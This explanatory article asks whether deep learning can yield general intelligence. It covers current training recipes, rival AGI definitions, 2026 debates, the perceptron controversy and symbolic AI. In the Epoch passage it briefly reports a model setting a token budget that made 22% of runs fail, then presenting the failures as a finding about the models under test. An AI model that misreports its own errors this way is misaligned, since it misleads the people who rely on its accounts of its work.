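# Whether deep learning can yield general intelligence or only narrow pattern recognition

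## The question and the terms it is asked in

Deep learning is a method of training neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic units, by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce a measured error. Since the 1950s researchers have disagreed about what such networks can achieve. Some expect them to reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others think the networks only do pattern recognition, which means mapping inputs to outputs by their statistical likeness to past examples. On that view deep learning yields narrow systems, good at the kind of task they were trained for and little else.

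### How a network computes and learns

Each unit in a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a network as one function composed of many small ones. Without the non-linear functions, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so depth would add nothing.

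Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and 0.3 and a bias of 0.1. Its output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.4. If the right answer is 2.4, the output is too low by 1, and the squared error is 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses the slope of that error, which is how fast the error changes as a weight changes. For the first weight the slope is 2 × (1.4 − 2.4) × 2 = −4, so raising the weight lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the slope, by the size of the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7. The output rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 0.36.

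Real training adjusts all the weights at once, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the slopes in the earlier layers, and repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so the method can work on problems that no programmer knows how to spell out. This also leads to the dispute, because many different internal procedures can produce the same low error on the same examples.

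### The present recipe

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. Because the right answer is always the next token in the text, developers can train on vast quantities of text without paying anyone to label it.

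Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. The program might run code against a set of tests or compare a number with a known answer, so the method suits fields where answers are easy to check. This training also makes the model more likely to work through intermediate steps in text before answering, and developers call the result a reasoning model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model it released in September 2026, OpenAI attributes the model to investment in pretraining (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model do what people intend).

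In use, the model can use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and it runs inside a harness, the software that handles its memory, tools and repeated calls. The harness can greatly affect the model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, and on one of them no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. A claim about what "a network" can or cannot do is therefore often a claim about a network and its harness together.

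### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Some definitions of general intelligence focus on breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the lasting retention of new information from experience. The total needs to be interpreted with care, because a system with full marks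 in everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% and still be unable to retain anything new it learned.

OpenAI defines AGI by the work it can do. Its charter, which *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI, the company's target, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something people outside the field care about. It also mixes ability with economics, because an employer may replace a worker with a machine that is cheaper but not better.

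ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the capacity to learn any skill that people can, "as efficiently as a human can". This definition is based on efficiency of learning and follows the researcher François Chollet, who distinguishes intelligence from accumulated skill.

These measures can give very different results for the same model, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3 it reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between calls, and in a run with that harness it needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. That is better than human by the game's own measure of learning efficiency. Astra did much worse at office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of the research organisation Epoch AI, such as designing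 graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and its work on every task would have been sent back for revision or thrown out. In one pilot experiment it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test.

One small organisation's tasks are a small sample of "most economically valuable work", but broader evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, to a human standard. The best result had been 2.5% when the index came out, less than eight months earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra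 at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others at Epoch, and all six also fell short of the employee standard.

Conversely, a system trained on every common occupation might do most paid work but still need thousands of examples to learn a new trade. It would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under ARC Prize's definition.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check a claim against different definitions of AGI. The claim was that AI systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, and he found that only a definition based on task performance could support it. He argues that the definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about capabilities cannot settle the matter alone. That seems right for systems with uneven abilities, but there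 would be much less disagreement about a system that did well on every measure.

### Three questions and a theorem

Even if people agreed on a definition, three questions would remain, which they often confuse. The first is whether any neural network, whatever its design or training, could be generally intelligent. The second is whether the recipe of text prediction, reinforcement learning and a good harness will produce general intelligence, given more computing power and refinement. The third is how strong success on tasks is as evidence of generality.

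The answers to these questions are largely independent. Someone can think a neural network could be generally intelligent and also think that current methods will not produce one. Test results can also make a system look more or less capable than it is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid digital work and concluded that even high scores would not imply full automation of a profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. GPT-5.6 Sol's early failures on ARC-AGI-3 made it look less capable than it was, since a change of harness removed many of them.

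A mathematical result, the universal approximation theorem, comes up often in these arguments. George Cybenko published a version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik and others soon extended it. Take any continuous function f on a compact set K, roughly a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, however small. Then some network with a single hidden layer, of the form

φ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N) + c,

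satisfies |f(x) − φ(x)| < ε for every x in K. Here σ is the non-linear function, which must not be a polynomial, N is the number of units, and the other letters on the right, apart from the input x, are weights and biases.

The case of a single input shows why this is plausible. With an S-shaped σ and large weights, a unit acts like a switch, giving nearly 0 below some threshold and nearly 1 above it. Subtracting a unit that switches at 3.1 from one that switches at 3.0 gives a narrow bump between the two. Enough of these bumps, placed side by side and each scaled to the height of the target curve at that point, add up to a function that follows the curve as closely as desired.

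The theorem answers one objection, that networks are too weak to represent complicated functions. Even *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, accepts that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. It objects that the theorem does not guarantee that training can find the right function, or that anyone can specify that function for a complex system. The possibility question therefore stays open, since the theorem covers fixed, continuous functions on a bounded range and sceptics dispute whether general intelligence is such a function. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that present networks are static approximators that cannot restructure themselves, and that the theorem therefore addresses the wrong level of abstraction.

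*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that the proof shows only that a large enough network exists, not that gradient descent will find the weights or that the necessary data and computing power are within reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these matters as separate branches of theory. Approximation concerns what a network can express, optimisation concerns whether training achieves it, and generalisation concerns how the result performs on new data.

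The evidence question depends on generalisation, where the theorem helps least. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that histograms have an equivalent approximation property. A histogram divides the range of inputs into boxes and stores one value for each, much like the row of bumps above. With a hundred inputs and ten divisions of each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. Nearly all of them stay empty after any feasible amount of training, and an empty box holds no information about a new case. Nobody considers histograms a candidate for general intelligence, even though they have this property. If neural networks do better on unfamiliar inputs, the reason must be something the theorem leaves out, such as a built-in tendency towards simple functions.

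### Who holds which view in 2026

Bui's position, that no amount of scale will bring current kinds of network to AGI, is at one end of the range of views. The better-known dispute is over which methods are needed to reach AGI, and three people set out their sides of it at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared a stage. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had recently left Meta to found his own company, spoke separately.

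In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei described a feedback loop in which models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next generation of models, which shortens the following round. He guessed that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and found it hard to see a model that can do everything a human can taking longer than a few years. He allowed that chip manufacturing and training time would slow the loop. Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He argued that programming and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their results are verifiable, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to test it. He also thought that coming up with a good question was much harder than answering one, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain.

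He described some of what he had in mind in a later talk. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) lists learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning. The memory gap is the reason GPT-5 scored zero. A harness can partly make up for it by carrying notes and earlier reasoning forward, but this doesn't change the model's weights.

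LeCun rejected training on text as a route to general intelligence. He said language models have done well because "language is easy", and that systems that can pass the bar exam have not led to domestic robots. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work that a system can use to predict the consequences of its actions. He would still use machine learning, but to learn such models from video.

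By September the argument had moved on to evidence. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize, whose test produced one of the most striking results, called the model meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the test's games are closed-ended and far simpler than the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian magazine Information Age that the test measures one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

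## The perceptron, and what was concluded from its limits

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron in 1957. It was one of the first neural networks that could learn from examples, and it set off the first public quarrel over how capable such networks could become. By the early 1970s most AI researchers believed that mathematical proofs had ruled out neural networks, but the proofs, though correct, applied only to some networks.

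### The machine and its publicity

The perceptron sorted patterns into classes. The Mark 1, a version built by Rosenblatt's group, had a "retina" of 400 light-sensitive cells in a grid. Wires ran from these cells to 512 association units, and from there to eight response units, whose on-or-off outputs were the machine's answer. The wiring between the retina and the association units was fixed and random, partly because Rosenblatt thought the fine wiring of the brain was random too. Only the weights between the association and response units could change, and electric motors changed them by turning variable resistors. The machine filled a room, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which is based on interviews with many of the people involved.

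Before the hardware existed, Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the simulation to reporters in Washington in July 1958. Given 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field, the simulated machine identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

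The test was much easier than the coverage suggested. Olazaran explains that the perceptron judged patterns similar if they covered much the same area of the retina. If the pictures had been squares and triangles of about the same size, placed on either side at random, the perceptron could not have told the shapes apart.

Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. That summer, in his laboratory's bulletin, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a coming machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also quotes him as saying that people could build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. His technical paper, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), was more careful. He thought the machine could learn to name a stimulus's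 colour if it was on the left and its shape if it was on the right. He thought relations between stimuli, as in "Name the object left of the square", were generally too difficult for it and would need a system "more advanced in principle than the perceptron".

### The learning rule and its guarantee

A response unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. Each training example comes with a target t, the answer the unit should give. If the unit's output is o, the rule that Rosenblatt published in 1960 changes the weights and the bias by

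Δwᵢ = η(t − o)xᵢ and Δb = η(t − o),

where η is the learning rate. A correct answer changes nothing. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the weights of its active inputs go up, and in the opposite case they go down.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which is 1 if at least one input is 1. All its weights start at zero, η is 1, and the examples come round in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The unit makes five mistakes, and the rule corrects the weights after each:

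| Mistake | Input | Output | Target | New w₁ | New w₂ | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the last set of weights the unit answers all four cases correctly, so learning stops.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, and training keeps returning to every example, the perceptron's learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

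A short 1962 proof by Albert Novikoff also limits the number of corrections. Treat the bias as one more weight, on an input that is always 1, and start from zero with η = 1. Let u be a list of weights of length 1 that solves the problem, and let γ be its margin, the smallest distance by which it gets any example right. Each correction increases the overlap w·u by at least γ, so after k corrections the overlap is at least kγ. Because the rule corrects the weights only when they are wrong, each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of w, where R is the length of the longest input. After k corrections, the length of w is at most R√k. The overlap cannot exceed the length of w, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ R²/γ². For "or", the limit is 27 corrections, and the rule needed five.

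The theorem doesn't say which tasks have a solution, and it promises nothing about examples outside the training set.

### Exclusive-or

The function "exclusive-or" is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For a single unit to compute it, the weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- (0,0) gives 0, so b < 0
- (1,0) gives 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0
- (0,1) gives 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0
- (1,1) gives 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

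Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, and so is w₁ + w₂ + b. The fourth condition requires it to be negative, so no such weights exist. Geometrically, a unit divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1).

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. This hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit also receives both inputs with weights of 1, has a bias of −0.5, and receives the hidden unit's output with a weight of −2. With one input on, its sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and it outputs 1. With both on, the sum is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 and it outputs 0. With neither on, the sum is −0.5 and it outputs 0.

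The association units of the Mark 1 were already hidden units of this kind, but with fixed weights. The whole machine could therefore compute exclusive-or on two points if one of its association units happened to have the right connections. It was harder to determine what the machine could do with a large picture when each association unit received only a small part of it.

### Parity and connectedness

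Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert took up that problem in *Perceptrons* (1969). Both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a centre of symbolic AI. This was the rival approach then on the rise, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. They defined a perceptron as any device that computes a set of simple yes-or-no functions of a picture, takes a weighted sum of the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The simple functions correspond to the association units.

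Without limits on these functions, the definition would be trivial, because one function could do the whole task and the output could just pass on its answer. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted them in various ways. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each association unit receives points only from within a circle of fixed size. In an order-limited perceptron, each unit receives at most a fixed number of points, k, from anywhere on the retina.

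Parity is whether the number of black points is odd. It depends only on how many points are black, so if a machine whose association units each receive at most k points can compute parity, averaging its weighted sum over every rearrangement of the retina gives another machine that can. The averaged sum depends only on m, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, it must switch sides of the threshold each time m increases by one, from 0 to n, the size of the retina. That takes n crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times. So k must be at least n, and at least one association unit must receive the entire retina. In the Mark 1 an association unit could receive at most 40 of the 400 points, so no setting of the adjustable weights could have made it compute the parity of its retina.

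A figure is connected if all its black points form one piece. The proof for diameter-limited machines can use three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected exactly when the two links go opposite ways. Suppose both links start at the top, which leaves the bottom bar loose, and let s be the machine's total minus its threshold. The figure is disconnected, so a correct machine must have s ≤ 0. Moving only the left link to the bottom changes the total by p and connects the figure, so s + p > 0. Moving only the right link changes the total by q and also connects the figure, so s + q > 0.

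Moving both links changes the total by exactly p + q, because the bars are so long that no association unit receives points from both ends. Since q > −s ≥ 0, s + p + q > 0, so the machine classifies the figure as connected, even though the top bar is now loose. This is the exclusive-or proof again, with two links in place of two inputs. Order-limited machines also fail, because the number of points that some unit must receive grows with the retina. For a 100 by 100 grid, that number is many hundreds.

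Minsky and Papert noted that an ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. To test connectedness, for example, it can start at one black point, spread to its black neighbours, erase everything it reaches, and check whether any black points are left. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. He didn't count such failures as defects in a model of human perception. That is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of what people see at a glance. But people can still get the answer by counting the dots, while the machines that the theorems cover cannot get it at all for a picture of that size.

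The theorems limit what a machine can represent, so no learning rule could have overcome those limits. They would apply even if the association units were trained, as long as there was only one layer of them and each received input from a limited part of the retina. They don't apply to networks with loops, to units that receive input from the whole retina, or to deeper stacks of layers. A deep stack of small units can compute parity by taking the exclusive-or of pairs of points, then of pairs of results, and so on until one result is left. Nine rounds are enough for 400 points.

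Minsky and Papert commented only briefly on perceptrons with many layers, in a passage that Olazaran reproduces. They saw no reason to suppose that the virtues of the simple perceptron would carry over, and reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

### How backpropagation trains hidden layers

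Researchers had known for years that hidden units would help. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as his example in a 1961 review and noted that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. Bernard Widrow, who built similar machines at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with a target, so it doesn't work for hidden units, which have no targets. Training them requires determining how much each one contributed to an error in the final answer. This is difficult with on-or-off units because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

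Backpropagation solves both problems. It replaces the switch with a smooth S-shaped function, so that every small change has some effect, and it uses the chain rule to work backwards from the error. Suppose a hidden unit outputs h = 0.5 and feeds the output unit through a weight of v = −2. The final output is o = 0.6 and the target is 1. For the standard S-shaped function, the slope at an output of o is o(1 − o), so the squared error changes with the output unit's weighted sum at a rate of

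2(o − t) × o(1 − o) = 2 × (−0.4) × 0.24 = −0.192.

To get the rate for the hidden unit's weighted sum, multiply by the connecting weight and by the hidden unit's own slope:

−0.192 × v × h(1 − h) = −0.192 × (−2) × 0.25 = 0.096.

The rate is positive, so gradient descent lowers the hidden unit's weights on its active inputs. This makes sense because the hidden unit was lowering an output that was already too low. In a network with more layers, the same multiplication is repeated for each layer.

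Paul Werbos had worked out backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986, through David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines had been misplaced. They had no convergence theorem like Rosenblatt's, and backpropagation can get stuck at a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. But it worked on many problems that people tried, including exclusive-or.

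### Did the book end the research?

Minsky told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, still teaches that misreadings of the theorems led researchers to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade.

Papert told another version of the story, about money, as a fairy tale in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, which the website Daily Papert reproduces. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, live happily until the arrival of the rich Lord DARPA, who stands for the Pentagon's research agency. The artificial sister wants his funds for herself and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister with a book.

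The dates don't fit either version well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped working on neural networks in 1965 or 1966, when its funding was running out, and turned to a robot that used symbolic AI. Widrow's group also left neural networks at about the same time. Members of both groups told Olazaran that they had failed to train more than one layer, and both groups had more promising work to do. Widrow's learning rule for single layers was later useful in antennas and telephone lines.

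Rosenblatt carried on, but with too little money for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who helped run the Navy's research funding, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, remembered that Rosenblatt had large grants, which disappeared after the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that tied research money to military needs. The two men disagreed about how much money Rosenblatt had, but neither blamed the book for his funding problems.

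This does not clear Minsky and Papert of responsibility, since they had been making many of the same arguments for years. Minsky debated Rosenblatt in public from the late 1950s, published criticisms in 1961, and consulted for the Stanford Research Institute. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind their research, and that they wanted to stop funding for work they considered misleading.

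Some work on neural networks continued after 1969. Until shortly before his death in 1971, Rosenblatt was building a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. Stephen Grossberg, who had started in the late 1960s, kept working through the 1970s. But he wrote that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years could confirm the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's campaign.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that people came to read the book as a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI had become established, with its own funding and authority. He belongs to a school of sociology that holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, and in his thesis he finds nothing inherently compelling in Minsky and Papert's criticism. That is hard to accept for the theorems, which are proved, and it conflicts with his own interviews, in which researchers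 gave a technical reason for leaving. His explanation works much better for the comment about sterility, a guess that many readers treated as a result. The book probably didn't start the decline, but it gave researchers who had left a respectable reason not to return.

### From one design to all networks

The theorems assume that each association unit receives only a limited part of the picture. They do not apply to networks without this limit, but many readers ignored that condition. Minsky and Papert sometimes ignored it too. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, they discussed Gamba perceptrons, which have a hidden layer of threshold units that can each receive the whole picture. They wrote that almost nothing was known about these machines, but that they believed the machines could do "little more than can a low order perceptron".

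A Gamba perceptron can compute parity, which no low-order perceptron can. It can do this for n points with n hidden units. The first unit switches on when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. The weights on their outputs alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1, so the total is 1 if the number of black points is odd and 0 if it is even.

By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue. They denied that the book had halted research. They argued that research had slowed because nobody could improve on Rosenblatt's way of assigning credit to the parts of a machine, and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that some problems require. They thought that little of importance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained by gradient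 descent would fail on larger problems because of local optima, enormous weights and slow learning. They expected intelligence to need many different mechanisms working together, each suited to its own kind of small problem.

This time Minsky and Papert addressed multilayer networks directly, but they had no theorem to support the forecast. Gradient descent now trains language models far larger than anything they could have tested, so the prediction about scale was wrong. Their case for many specialised mechanisms is harder to dismiss. In his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, the deep learning researcher Léon Bottou (2017) says that whether the book killed the research is "the wrong question". He would rather know what Minsky and Papert had found missing from the networks of the 1960s and 1980s, and he suspects that deep learning still lacks it.

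## Symbolic AI, from useful programs to a theory of intelligence

Symbolic AI, which became the dominant approach as work on perceptrons declined, began with programs that could prove theorems and solve puzzles. By 1976 two of its founders had developed a theory, based on such programs, of what any intelligent system must be. The programs were hard to extend, and critics of deep learning often cite them as an earlier case in which researchers mistook early success for progress towards general intelligence.

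### The General Problem Solver

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1957 they followed it with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they intended to solve problems in many subjects with a single method.

That method, means-ends analysis, compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that tends to reduce it. If the operation can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new, smaller goal. The cycle repeats until no difference is left.

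*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) shows GPS working on a problem in logic. The program has to turn R·(−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where the dot means "and", ∨ means "or", − means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then". The rules allow it to swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and to replace A ⊃ B with −A ∨ B.

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule | Result |
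|---|---|---|---|
| R·(−P ⊃ Q) | R is on the left, not the right | Swap the sides of "and" | (−P ⊃ Q)·R |
| (−P ⊃ Q)·R | The left part has ⊃, not ∨ | Replace A ⊃ B with −A ∨ B | (P ∨ Q)·R |
| (P ∨ Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of "or" | (Q ∨ P)·R |

In the middle step A stands for −P, so the rule gives "not not P", which is P.

GPS tests each rule before using it. In the first step, it considers the swap rule for "or" first and rejects it because the main connective is "and". It also ranks differences by difficulty. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* includes a longer trace of the same problem, in which GPS picks an unsuitable rule, finds that making the expression fit it would be no easier than its current goal, and abandons the rule. Without that check, it could keep setting itself harder and harder subgoals.

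Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic. The core of the program took 4,700 words of computer memory and dealt only with abstract objects, differences and operators. Another 2,100 words held the logic material, including a table of which rules reduce which differences. With a further 900 words, the same core could attempt the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat has to carry both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

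The core was general in that it did not change from one task to the other. But the programmers wrote the table of differences and rules, which contains much of what someone has to understand about a subject to solve problems in it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had acknowledged this kind of limit when they wrote that a program, viewed as a theory of behaviour, covers one organism in one class of situations, and must change if either does. Newell later worked increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of GPS and its relatives, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), and in his last decade concentrated on a more general system, Soar.

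### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon proposed a general law, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (published in 1976). It holds that symbols, together with processes for manipulating them, are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, called an expression. A symbol system holds a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a program that holds a memory address can reach whatever is stored there. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out. Any symbol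 can designate any expression, and there is essentially no limit on how many expressions the system can hold.

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system would prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be generally intelligent. They judged general intelligence by the scope of human action. A system had to be able to act in any real situation in a way that suited its ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

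The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence is weaker than it looks, because general-purpose computers fit the definition of a symbol system so well. If a neural network running on a computer became generally intelligent, the computer would be a symbol system that someone had organised to be intelligent. The sufficiency claim would then be right, though hardly in the way its proposers had in mind. The claim that symbol systems are necessary is stronger. It conflicts with connectionism, which tries to explain or build intelligence with networks of simple, adjustable units, unless the trained networks turn out to contain symbols.

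Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, like the germ theory of disease, rather than a theorem. They cited twenty years of programs as evidence of sufficiency and psychological research as evidence of necessity. They had taken many of the mechanisms of GPS from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and such models had come to dominate research on problem solving and long-term memory. They also counted the absence of specific rival theories as evidence, dismissing behaviourism and Gestalt psychology as too vague. They did not list neural networks, which had been out of favour since the perceptron dispute, among the rivals. The absence of a developed rival was weak evidence because hardly anyone was funding work on one.

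Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs performed at an expert level. They named a checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, as the best-known exceptions. Chess programs had reached the level of competent amateurs, while systems that had to see, hear or move about were far below human performance. But they saw no sign yet of a limit to the approach, and thought that progress was held back mainly by modest resources.

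Newell and Simon also hypothesised that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means generating possible solutions and using rules of thumb to decide which to pursue. The rules of thumb matter because the number of branches grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With 30 possible moves per turn, looking six turns ahead in chess gives 729 million lines of play. Newell and Simon therefore warned against relying on the "brute force of computers", and thought experience had made brute-force chess look much less promising. Grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. Newell and Simon attributed much of their expertise to recognising familiar patterns, and thought a master-level program might need about 50,000 of them.

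### Four programs and their limits

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, did more than any other program to raise hopes that computers could understand language. It moved blocks and pyramids around a simulated table in response to typed English. An analysis that Jerz reproduces shows that it labelled "pick up a big red block" as a command and "a big red block" as an indefinite noun group, so any block of that description would do. Told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. It could also answer complicated questions, such as whether any block outside the box was narrower than the one it had been told to pick up.

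*SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that researchers who took this as a sign that understanding was fairly simple were overconfident but not unreasonable, since the approach had not yet failed on anything broader. But Winograd later recalled that he had worked through the published dialogue line by line, and that SHRDLU had only some chance of answering a question outside it. Nobody had pressed him for more than a demonstration. In a later interview quoted in the collection *Terry Winograd*, he said that successful communication in natural language depends on "the real intelligence on the part of the listener".

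The next generation of programs, called expert systems, gave up breadth for detailed knowledge of one field. MYCIN, from Stanford, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules its builders had drawn from specialists. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student prescribed for the same cases from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

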